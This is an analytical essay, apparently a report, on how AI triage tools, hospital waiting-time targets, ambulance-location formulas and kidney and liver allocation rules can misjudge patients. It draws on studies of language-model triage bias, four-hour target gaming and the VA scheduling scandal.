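A general-purpose language model is trained to predict text rather than triage labels. Its ranking of patients can therefore reflect any association between words in its training text, including the ways doctors write about patients they find difficult.

Early tests would have missed this. In a 2024 test reported by Healthcare Dive, a language model picked the more urgent of two patients in 89% of pairs, but its answers were checked against the triage levels already on record. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) criticises a test of this kind because the model read clinical notes that staff write only after the nurse has made the triage decision.

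Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published a harder test in npj Digital Medicine in October 2026. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the method. The researchers used emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts to pair patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. All three did well above chance when the records were neutral. The researchers then added details about the patient's history or circumstances and asked again.

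*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports on 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. When the record of the patient who later deteriorated also described frequent emergency visits, the models switched to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies had a similar effect in up to 9.5%. These are the largest effects, and results varied a lot between models, but the frequent-visitor detail was harmful in every model and at both hospitals.

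Models might be right to lower the priority of frequent visitors slightly, if those patients are less likely to be in danger on any given visit. Adding the detail to patients already known to have deteriorated would then make a reasonable adjustment look harmful. The experiment with wording partly answers this objection, because stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The phrases differed in content as well as tone. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". But recent heroin use is, if anything, a reason to see a patient sooner, so a model that lowers the patient's priority because of it is making a medical mistake.

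In Jarrett's study, race, language and insurance status did not cause consistent harmful shifts. This is only partly reassuring, because *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found bias by sex and race in tests of language models for triage. The two teams used different methods, and neither result can replace a test of the model a hospital plans to buy. Jarrett's study also compared only two patients at a time and did not examine a system in use.

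### The patient who feels "just off"

Basu argues that sorting patients is legitimate only to the extent that it reflects need, and that software may instead favour those who can describe their illness in terms it recognises. The column gives the example of a woman who says she is "just off", which gives a triage program much less useful information than a report of crushing chest pain.

The evidence is strongest for the chatbots and apps people use before they reach a hospital. In a study summarised in AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, chatbots performed much worse when people described a medical scenario in conversation, often leaving out information the chatbot needed. The chatbots named the right diagnosis 34% of the time and recommended appropriate care 44% of the time, no better than people using a search engine. In a test of ChatGPT Health,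 OpenAI's consumer health tool, a dismissive comment from a relative made the tool far more likely to steer a patient away from emergency care, according to a summary by datadrivenmed. The tool also directed patients away from emergency care in over half of true emergencies, even though clinicians had written the scenarios, so vague descriptions cannot fully explain the errors.

Basu's argument is less secure inside the emergency department, because its most striking figures describe triage by nurses. These include the finding that a third of the patients in greatest danger did not get the most urgent ranking. A model that uses age, vital signs and medical history might rank the woman who feels "just off" higher than a hurried nurse would, because those facts do not depend on how well she describes her symptoms. No one has yet directly compared nurses and software on patients with vague complaints.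 Until someone does, Basu's argument supports testing for this failure more strongly than it supports the view that nurses would do better.

### Testing the questions as well as the answer

Some newer evaluations look at how a tool reaches its answer. Heerschap and colleagues' framework, SAFE-Triage, combines ratings by people and by another language model, automated measures, and simulated cases of rare or dangerous illnesses. It covers medical judgement, communication with the patient, and the summary the tool writes for clinicians.

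They tried it on two tools meant to advise patients before they reach hospital. One was a language model, GPT-5.2, with written instructions. The other asked mostly fixed yes-or-no questions, set the urgency level with a statistical model, and used a language model to write the text. The table compares the tools' urgency levels with those nurses had recorded for 10,030 past visits. The last row is an exception and comes from 40 cases run 20 times each.

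| Measure | Language model | Statistical model with fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurse's level | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Less urgent, among patients the nurse put at level 1 | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Less urgent, among acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Average share of repeated runs giving the most common level | 85% | 100% |

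The second tool gave the same answer every time but was wrong more often. A developer who tested only for consistency would have preferred it. It also scored better on automated readability measures. The doctors found the first tool's text clearer, but they knew which tool had produced each text.

The doctors rated both tools lowest on whether the questions gathered enough information. In the simulated conversations, the second tool accepted only yes or no, and the researchers entered "no" for any symptom missing from the patient's notes. As a result, 78% of the answers were "no". A real patient who was unsure would also have to answer yes or no, which is close to the failure Basu fears.

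There is no settled standard for judging these tools. Heerschap and colleagues compared them with the nurse's triage level, which has the errors described above and draws on vital signs the tools were not given. Jarrett's team used later deterioration, which avoids copying the nurse but misses patients whom prompt treatment saved. A hospital can learn from both standards, especially by having doctors review cases where the two differ. It can also change one detail in a record at a time, as the UT Southwestern team did, to see whether the ranking changes even though the patient's condition is the same.

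Under either standard, the results cannot show whether the tools can safely tell a patient to stay at home or see a family doctor, which is much of what a patient-facing triage tool is for. All 10,030 visits ended in hospital admission, and nurses had put only 43 of them at level 4 or 5.

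## Do waiting-time targets harm patients or help them?

Governments set throughput targets for hospitals long before AI tools were available to help meet them. The best-studied example is England's four-hour limit on stays in emergency departments. After the limit took effect, an unusual number of patients left just before four hours. Critics have treated that spike as a sign of gaming, but three economists used it to estimate that the target saved lives.

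### Four hours from arrival

The target came into force across England in December 2004. It required hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The four hours included examination and treatment. The government lowered the figure to 95% in November 2010.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, describe the pressure this put on hospitals. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% level in any week was fined about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Most departments employed staff to monitor how long patients had been there, and used software that alerted doctors as the limit approached, for instance by changing a colour on the screen at three hours.

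A hospital's score was the share of patients who left within four hours of arriving. Shortening a patient's stay from 4 hours 5 minutes to 3 hours 55 minutes raised the score, but shortening it from 11 hours to 5 did not.

### Trolleys that became beds

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined the early years of the policy, when the government also published star ratings for hospitals. According to official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people came.

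Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of five kinds of gaming. Patient departures peaked at four hours. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while their performance counted. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them in time, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency admissions within 12 hours, and hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and classifying them as beds.

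Some of these practices are more harmful than others. Extra staff help patients for as long as the staff are there, and a peak at four hours may mean that doctors hurried rather than that anyone falsified a time. Holding patients in ambulances is worse because it shortens only the recorded wait.

Patients' accounts suggest that the official figures overstated performance but that some of the improvement was real. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was because nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the hospitals being assessed.

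The most serious harm they describe came from a different target, for new outpatient appointments. A large hospital's eye service met this target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

### An estimate of the lives saved

None of this shows whether the four-hour target made emergency patients more or less likely to die. That is hard to establish because the target applied to every hospital at once, and there were no systematic records of waiting times from before it. Gruber and colleagues got round this with bunching, a method that uses the spike, and applied it to records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013.

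They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They assumed that the target affected only stays of between 180 and 400 minutes. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside that range and used it to estimate what the counts inside would have been without the target. They set the upper end of the range so that the extra departures before four hours equalled the missing ones after four hours. By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes. Patients who left before the limit because of the target left 59 minutes earlier on average.

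Deaths are harder to compare, because patients with longer stays tend to be sicker. If the target moves some of them to the other side of the limit, the death rate among patients leaving before four hours will rise even if nobody's health has changed. The researchers therefore calculated the death rate to expect from this mixing alone:

expected rate = (1 − m) × d₁ + m × d₂

Here m is the share of patients leaving in the last hour before the limit who would have left after it without the target. The death rates without the target are d₁ for patients who would have left before the limit anyway and d₂ for those who would have left after it.

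Suppose d₁ is 2.5%, d₂ is 3.5% and m is 40%. The expected rate is then 2.9%. If 2.5% of these patients actually die, the target has lowered the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, although a simple comparison with d₁ would show no change. The inputs are invented, but Gruber and colleagues estimated the same reduction in deaths within 30 days. The table gives their other main estimates.

| Outcome | Change due to the target | Relative change |
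|---|---|---|
| Time in the department, affected patients | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Patients admitted to hospital | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Tests per patient | +0.1 | +5% |
| Inpatient costs over 30 days | +$126 per patient | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |
| Deaths within a year | about −0.3 percentage points | −3% |

Hospitals seem to have made many of the extra admissions to stop the waiting-time clock. The admissions led to no significant increase in inpatient procedures or days in hospital, and Gruber and colleagues regard them largely as placeholders. The government still had to pay for them, and the target cost $129 per patient, including a $3 rise in emergency department costs. Dividing that by the fall in one-year mortality gives about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasts only a year.

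The critics were therefore right that the target distorted medical decisions, but fewer patients died. The researchers attribute the fall in deaths to shorter stays rather than extra admissions. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the most severe had the largest cuts in length of stay and the largest falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but about the same fall in deaths. Most of the fall in deaths was in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

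### Is 14% too large?

The estimate is reliable only if doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. The researchers checked this by comparing characteristics that a target cannot change. Patients who left earlier because of the target were similar in age to those who still stayed past four hours, and as likely to have come by ambulance. They had slightly more previous illness, which would make the estimate too low. The two groups could still have differed in ways the records don't show.

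The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. To test this, the researchers looked at new arrivals when many other patients were close to the limit. New arrivals expected to stay more than three hours were delayed further, but those with shorter expected stays were not. This supports the assumption, but it also shows that doctors gave priority to patients because they were close to the limit, which does not measure how sick they were.

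The effect is surprisingly large, at one death avoided for every 250 patients, whose stays became less than an hour shorter on average. A study of more than five million patients in England, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED...*, found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited between six and eight hours for admission. All of those patients were ill enough to be admitted, compared with only about 40% of those in the bunching estimate. But even if every death avoided was among that 40%, the rate would be about one per 100 admitted patients, for a much smaller difference in time. Both studies suggest that long stays are dangerous. The comparison makes the 14% estimate look high, but can't show that it is wrong.

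The estimate describes what would happen if the limit disappeared and staff, software and funding stayed the same, so it leaves out any benefit from the changes hospitals made to meet the target. It also leaves out some harms, such as those to patients whose operations hospitals cancelled. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) kept the 21-minute and 14% figures in the version published in the Review of Economics and Statistics. Research has also linked Australia's similar four-hour rule to lower mortality in hospital.

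### Antibiotics for patients without pneumonia

American hospitals had a different four-hour target. Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, assessed them on how often they gave pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The target had respectable evidence behind it. *Timing of Antibiotic Administration and Outcomes for Medicare Patients Hospitalized With Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Houck, Bratzler and colleagues, 2004) found that 11.6% of older patients treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later.

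However, a doctor often cannot tell within four hours whether a patient has pneumonia. A hospital could protect its score by giving antibiotics to anyone who might have it. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003, before the four-hour rule, and in 2005, after it. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%.

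So by 2005, about four in ten of these patients had something else. They risked side effects from drugs they may not have needed, and a wrong diagnosis can delay the right treatment. *Antibiotic Timing and Errors in Diagnosing Pneumonia* (Welker et al., 2008) also found that diagnosis became less accurate when the limit fell from eight hours to four, and that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner. Medicare later relaxed the limit to six hours and then dropped the measure.

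### The date the veteran wanted

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, had a goal of seeing patients within 14 days. It calculated the wait as

recorded wait = appointment date − desired date

and its own schedulers typed in the desired date. A scheduler could look up the first free appointment, perhaps three months away, and enter that day as the one the patient wanted. The recorded wait was then zero.

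In 2014 the VA's inspector general investigated the Phoenix hospital system. According to the hospital system's data, a sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the investigators found that the average was 115 days. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting without being on the official list. The investigators identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

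The problem extended beyond Phoenix. In a national audit that year, 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. The VA then abandoned the 14-day goal. Some English hospitals had done something similar a decade earlier. Bevan and Hood cite an official finding that nine NHS organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

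### Why the four-hour target did better

Long emergency stays are most common among the sickest patients, so limiting them saved the most time for people likely to be harmed by delay. The link between delay and harm was weaker for antibiotics, where the difference in deaths was about one percentage point, and only among people who really had pneumonia. A month's wait for an appointment is dangerous for some patients and a nuisance for many, but the VA's 14-day goal did not distinguish between them.

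Hospitals and clinics recorded their own performance in all of these cases, but some numbers were easier to falsify than others. Other people can see a patient arrive at reception and leave the department, and Gruber and colleagues estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of the times in their data. A scheduler's record of the date a patient wanted was easier to falsify, because only the patient could contradict it and the patient never saw it.

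A target's effect on patients also depends on whether staff can change who counts. Doctors decided which patients had pneumonia, schedulers decided who was on the official list, and the English eye service could delay follow-up patients because only new ones counted. The four-hour target covered everyone who arrived, which left fewer ways to avoid it. One way left was to admit a patient to stop the clock, which was wasteful but put the patient in a ward with doctors and nurses.

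The cases also differ in whether staff could meet the target honestly. English emergency departments could work faster, and for several years nearly all of their patients left within four hours. The VA concluded in its own audit that 14 days was unattainable with the staff and appointments it had. Schedulers were under pressure to report a number they could not achieve, and they had little choice but to invent it. There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most.

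### What crowding tools are scored on

Designers of machine-learning tools for emergency departments use many of the same measures. Cheng and colleagues built a program that requests ward beds before doctors have decided whom to admit, and they judged it by boarding time, length of stay and how long prepared beds stood empty. The program treats beds as interchangeable, which suits some hospitals better than others. In the hospital group they worked with, the share of emergency admissions going to general medicine ranged from 16% to 70% across hospitals. The gains persisted in simulations where only some beds could be requested early, but these measures don't show whether each patient reached a ward suited to their illness.

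Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, used a simulation to test a tool that predicts how many people will be in the waiting room six hours ahead. If the forecast is high enough, the hospital activates its full capacity protocol for crowding, which in the simulation added ten hallway beds and five temporary nurses and halted transfers from other hospitals. The researchers compared this with activating the protocol only once the department was already crowded. They scored both approaches on length of stay, waiting time, time spent above a crowding limit, and the number and duration of activations.

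Acting early reduced the time above the limit and activated the protocol more often, but for less time on each occasion. At the middle setting, the average stay was about 4 minutes shorter and the average wait was less than a minute shorter, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The crowding limit is a doubtful measure of success because it moves. It is calculated as

limit = μ + zσ

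where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the number of people waiting over the previous 48 hours, and z is a setting from 1 to 3. If an average of 10 people have been waiting, with a standard deviation of 4, the limit at z = 2 is 18. After two bad days with an average of 25 and the same standard deviation, the limit is 33, so a waiting room with 30 people in it no longer counts as crowded.

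Halting transfers also resembles ambulances queuing outside English hospitals. It reduces the number of people in the waiting room, but the patients who would have come are still ill elsewhere, and none of the five scores includes them.

Neither study measured deaths, deteriorations or return visits. The English mortality result gives some reason to think that shorter stays help, but that benefit was greatest for severely ill patients. A tool that shortened the average stay equally by sending people with sprains home sooner would score just as well, but might not prevent any deaths.

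### What a six-hour stay contains

A long stay can be a sign of neglect or of careful treatment, and the total length of stay doesn't show which. Fasolino (2026), in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, tried to break down the total by reconstructing each patient's path through the department from a hospital's computer records. The 1,754 stays averaged 6.58 hours. The largest block of time was between consecutive checks of a patient's vital signs. These gaps averaged 93 minutes and added up to about 3,360 hours, or 29% of all the time patients spent there.

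Some of that time was probably necessary, since doctors observe certain patients for hours to see whether they get worse. Some of it may have been due to boarding or a shortage of nurses. Fasolino could not separate these causes because the records contained nothing about staff or beds. Cutting the average stay by an hour could therefore have removed either pointless waiting or observation that someone needed.

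Fasolino is more confident about the gap between the last recorded activity and discharge, which averaged 48 minutes. Fasolino calls this time administrative and proposes reducing it to 20 minutes. However, the records covered only six kinds of event, which did not include scans, blood tests or doctors' examinations. During some of those 48 minutes, a doctor may have been waiting for a result or deciding whether it was safe to send the patient home.

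The paper also reports that patients at the second most urgent triage level stayed 8.03 hours on average, while those at the most urgent level stayed 5.83. Fasolino interprets this as an inversion of priorities in which urgent patients wait longer than critical ones. That may be right, but the figures measure whole stays rather than waiting time alone. Critical patients could have left sooner because they went straight to an operating theatre or intensive care.

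The recorded time from arrival to triage was plainly wrong. It was exactly one second for every patient, presumably because the computer system logged both events together. A hospital with a target for time to triage would have met it for every patient, according to these records.

### England's target in 2026

The 95% standard still exists, but the NHS last met it over a full year in 2013-14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), performance fell to 70.8% in 2022-23 and rose to 74.9% by 2025-26. It was 76% in May 2026, according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*. The current goal is 85% by 2028-29.

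These totals combine major emergency departments, where 60.9% of patients left within four hours in 2025-26, with eye units, minor injury centres and similar services, where about 96% did. The figures imply that major departments handled roughly 60% of visits. If that share stays the same, they must reach about 78% for the NHS to achieve 85% overall. But the NHS could also reach 85% without any improvement in major departments if their share of visits fell to about 31%. NHS England wants more people to use the smaller centres. That may be good for people with minor injuries such as sprained ankles, but it would raise the national figure even if nothing changed for patients with heart attacks.

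Hospitals also get no credit under the four-hour limit for helping a patient who has already passed it, and nearly four in ten patients in major departments now stay longer than four hours. Stays of 12 hours or more rose from about 3% of visits before the pandemic to about 10% in 2025-26. The Office for National Statistics found that people who stay that long are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who stay two hours, though sicker patients may also stay longer. In 2025 NHS England set a limit of 10% of visits for these stays, which the NHS met that year even though the rate was more than three times its pre-pandemic level.

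Most of the recent interim targets applied only to the month of March. According to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026), hospitals could also earn a share of £80 million in March 2026 by meeting or moving towards ambitious four-hour and 12-hour levels. National performance reached 77.1%, short of the 78% target. After a similar scheme in March 2025, performance fell back in April even though fewer patients came. This resembles what Bevan and Hood described two decades earlier, when hospitals brought in extra staff for the period being measured.

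A shortage of beds limits what any target can achieve. NHS England's analysis suggests that performance might return to 95% with 115,000 to 120,000 hospital beds, compared with about 103,000 now. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave took up 14.7% of bed days.

*NHS Accelerates AI Rollout to Reduce Waiting Times and Improve Patient Care* (GMJ News, 2026) describes the expansion of AI triage in the NHS App and of AI tools that help clinicians with their notes, both partly intended to shorten waits. The National Audit Office recommends that hospitals make more use of digital tools for managing patient flow, and cites a high-performing hospital where everyone could see which beds were free and where each patient was in their treatment. But it found that NHS England concentrates on measuring how long people wait, and does not routinely measure whether they get the right treatment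 at the right time. Without that information, it will be hard to tell whether a tool that shortens waits has also improved care.

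## What do response-time and transplant formulas leave out?

Ambulance planners often put a cut-off much like England's four-hour limit into the software that decides where ambulances wait for calls. Researchers have published this formula and those for matching kidney donors and ranking liver patients, so readers can work out what each one leaves out and who would gain from a different one.

### Four minutes and seven minutes score the same

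Planners count a call as covered if an ambulance can reach it within a set time. The usual objective is to make this share as large as possible:

coverage = calls reached within the limit / all calls

In North America, a common standard is to reach 90% of urgent calls within 8 minutes.

Suppose a service with an 8-minute limit has one ambulance and a choice of two sites. Each year, 100 people in the town centre and 20 in a suburb have a cardiac arrest. Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, give a survival curve from a study of cardiac arrests in Ontario:

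s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t))

where t is the response time in minutes. A patient's chance of survival is 15.1% if the ambulance takes 4 minutes, 7.5% if it takes 7 and 4.6% if it takes 9.

| Site | Time to centre | Time to suburb | Coverage | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two | 7 minutes | 6 minutes | 100% | 9.4 |
| Near the centre | 4 minutes | 9 minutes | 83% | 16.0 |

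A program that maximises coverage picks the site between the two, and six or seven more people die each year. Reaching 100 people three minutes sooner adds nothing to coverage. The formula also gives no credit for reaching the suburb in nine minutes, although some patients there would still survive, and the score would be the same if the ambulance took half an hour.

The coverage objective benefits people in the suburb, whose chance of surviving a cardiac arrest is 9.5% with the first site and 4.6% with the second. Maximising survivors favours densely populated places, which some would call unfair. Erkut and colleagues note the counterargument that equal access means spending far more to save a life in the countryside than in a city. Most services already accept some inequality. The most common North American response-time limits are 9 minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness.

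### Counting survivors in Edmonton

Erkut and colleagues replaced coverage with the expected number of survivors as the objective for placing ambulance stations, and tested the change on emergency call data from Edmonton, Canada, with 16 possible sites. The plans that maximised coverage had up to 7.7% fewer expected survivors than the plans that maximised survival, depending on the number of stations. Under the coverage objective, going from eight stations to nine reduced the expected number of survivors, which can happen when stations are moved to bring distant places just inside the response-time limit. Thirteen stations covered every call, so a fourteenth could not improve coverage, but under the survival objective each extra station still increased the expected number of survivors.

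Minimising the average response time did worse than coverage, with up to 23.5% fewer survivors. An average counts every minute equally, but on the Ontario curve, cutting a response from 20 minutes to 15 raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 7 to 4 raises it by more than seven points.

The survival objective's advantage over coverage shrank as the researchers made their models more realistic. Travel times vary, so an ambulance that usually takes 7 minutes will sometimes take 9. Once a model allows for this, coverage becomes a probability that falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. The survival objective then produced only 0.9% more survivors on average, and the two objectives did equally well in half of the 16 comparisons. When the models also allowed for ambulances being busy with other calls, the survival objective did better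 in 43 of 126 comparisons, worse in 32 and equally well in 51. It could do worse because the search method for these models does not always find the best plan. A service that already uses a detailed coverage model may therefore gain little by switching to a survival objective.

The survival figures also assume that every urgent call follows the same survival curve as a cardiac arrest, the only condition for which the researchers had curves. In Calgary in 2004, chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems made up only 17.4% of the highest-priority calls. The figures are useful for comparing plans, but they don't predict how many people a city would save. A service would need separate curves for strokes, bleeding and breathing problems, and even those would leave out pain and disability.

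Response-time limits remain common. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that many services and researchers still judge performance by response times, often by whether 80% or 90% of them fall below a threshold. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tests a new way of directing ambulances, but assigns them to their home stations based on coverage within 10 minutes.

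### The patient a kidney exchange passes over

Kidney exchanges usually maximise the number of transplants, which is much closer to what patients need than a response time. Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but whose kidney their body would reject. An exchange arranges swaps among such pairs. In a two-way swap, each donor gives a kidney to the other's patient. Three pairs can swap in a ring, and a donor who has no patient of their own can start a chain. A program searches for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants without using any pair twice. Most exchanges also give each possible transplant a weight set by a committee.

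Highly sensitised patients have antibodies against most donors' tissue. In the US national kidney exchange, the term means that at least 80% of donors are incompatible with them. *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) reports that they made up about 60% of the patients in that exchange. On the ordinary American waiting list, their median wait was about three times that of less sensitised patients.

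Suppose pair 1 could swap with pair 4, whose patient is highly sensitised and has no other possible match. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 could instead swap in a ring. The ring produces three transplants and the swap produces two, so the program selects the ring. Pair 4's patient appears in only one possible swap, so most combinations with many transplants leave this patient out, even though nobody decided that the patient mattered less. The same thing can happen the next time the program runs.

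If the exchange gave patient 4 priority, neither patient 2 nor patient 3 would get a kidney. One more person gets a kidney under the original objective, so anyone arguing for priority has to explain why one fewer transplant is acceptable.

### Half a match per run

The price of fairness is the share of the total that an exchange gives up by following a fairer rule:

price of fairness = (N − F) / N

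where N is the largest possible number of matches and F is the number under the fairer rule. In the example, it is one third.

Dickerson and colleagues used 73 real runs of the US kidney exchange between October 2010 and August 2013 to test a strict rule that first matches as many highly sensitised patients as possible and only then maximises the total. On average, the rule reduced matches by 4.09%, or 0.55 of a match per run. About half the runs lost no matches, but the worst lost a third. A patient who misses a match stays in the pool and may get one in a later run, so a lost match does not always mean a lost transplant.

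In theory the loss from fairness rules should be smaller. The same researchers proved that in very large pools without chains it is at most 2/33, or about 6%, and roughly 1.5% with the mix of blood types found in the United States. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) found that the loss is also small when the exchange uses chains. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) puts it below 1% in typical large exchanges and concludes that real exchanges could adopt fairness rules with minimal loss. That conclusion is too strong for small pools. In 2014 the largest exchanges held a couple of hundred pairs at most, and in a pool that small, matching a single hard-to-match patient may require a pair that a large swap depends on.

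A strict rule can also lead a program to choose matches that will probably fail. Most matches never lead to a transplant, for instance because later tests find a problem. When Dickerson and colleagues allowed for this and assumed that some matches were far more likely to succeed than others, some runs lost nearly all their value under the strict rule, because it forced the program to choose matches that included a highly sensitised patient even when they were very unlikely to succeed.

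Milder rules avoid the worst of this. An exchange can increase the weight of each transplant for a highly sensitised patient by a percentage, and the US exchange already used a version of this rule. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) describes another rule, by McElfresh and Dickerson, that limits the price of fairness. But *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) warns that prioritising highly sensitised patients can disadvantage those who cannot wait long. Neither the number of transplants nor the number of highly sensitised patients matched shows how soon each patient would die without a transplant.

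### Asking the public to break ties

Committees usually choose the weights in kidney exchange algorithms. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried deriving them from the public's judgments instead. They first asked 100 people online which characteristics a kidney policy should consider, and the most common answers concerned age and health. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

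The participants chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. The researchers turned the choices into weights with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(choosing i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ is the weight of patient i. The top patient's weight was 1 and the next one's was 0.236, so the model expects people to prefer the first to the second 81% of the time. It doesn't follow that they think saving the first patient is worth saving four of the second. Nobody had asked them to compare different numbers of patients, so the researchers used the weights only to break ties. Their program finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the combination with the highest total weight among those that reach this number.

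In simulations of five years of daily matching, the program matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the weights, but with them it matched the highest-weighted kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-weighted kind. The weights affected almost exclusively pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those where the patient has type O. The order of the weights mattered, but their exact size made little difference.

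This method would not have helped patient 4, because a tie-breaker can never choose two transplants over three. It changes which hard-to-match patients get a kidney, but not how many do. The weights also reflect more than need or benefit. Participants generally preferred a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker with no other illness, possibly because they blamed the heavy drinker. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, partly because the participants may not have been representative and had no expert advice.

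### Five years with a new liver

The UK's liver scheme estimates benefit directly. Before 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. A working group then looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated rules based on need, on survival after a transplant, and on benefit, the difference between the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review, reports that in simulation the benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and maximised life-years.

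NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, introduced the resulting Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. In simplified form,

score = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is how many of the next five years the patient can expect to live with the liver on offer, and Y₀ is how many without a transplant. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and tumour size, and 6 about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

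The five-year horizon limits what a young patient can gain. The table gives invented figures for two patients with the same blood test results.

| Patient's age | Years alive out of the next five, without a transplant | Years alive out of the next five, with one | Score | Years gained over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 27 |
| 62 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 11 |

The liver transplant formula doesn't count anything beyond the fifth year after a transplant. Older patients will therefore tend to outrank younger ones whenever age shortens expected survival on the waiting list by more than it shortens survival in those first five years.

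A short horizon is defensible because predictions for 20 or 30 years ahead would be very uncertain, and a lifetime formula could leave older patients with almost no chance of a transplant. The last column also overstates what the 30-year-old loses, since someone who misses this liver may survive to receive another.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates became more equal across ages, and fewer patients died soon after joining the list. Some older patients are presumably alive because of the change. Whether the younger patients' loss was unfair depends on whether the aim is to prevent deaths in the next few years or to save as many years of life as possible. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant said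 it expected progress on both, with more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the list.

### Patients with liver cancer

A person with a small liver tumour may have a liver that still works well. They can then expect to survive fairly long without a transplant, so subtracting that time from their expected survival with one leaves a small gain. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of American patients, estimated that over five years a transplant gave most patients with the most common liver cancer between 0.12 and 1.96 extra years, and most other patients between 2.48 and 3.45. A five-year benefit score will therefore rank many cancer patients low.

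If the estimates are right, that may be the best use of the livers. But the UK score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, when the real alternative is often a transplant later. A tumour can grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile, so a patient who seems able to wait may lose the chance. The UK score also uses separate survival models for patients with and without cancer, so an error in one could move all the cancer patients up or down the list. The American study used a single model for both groups.

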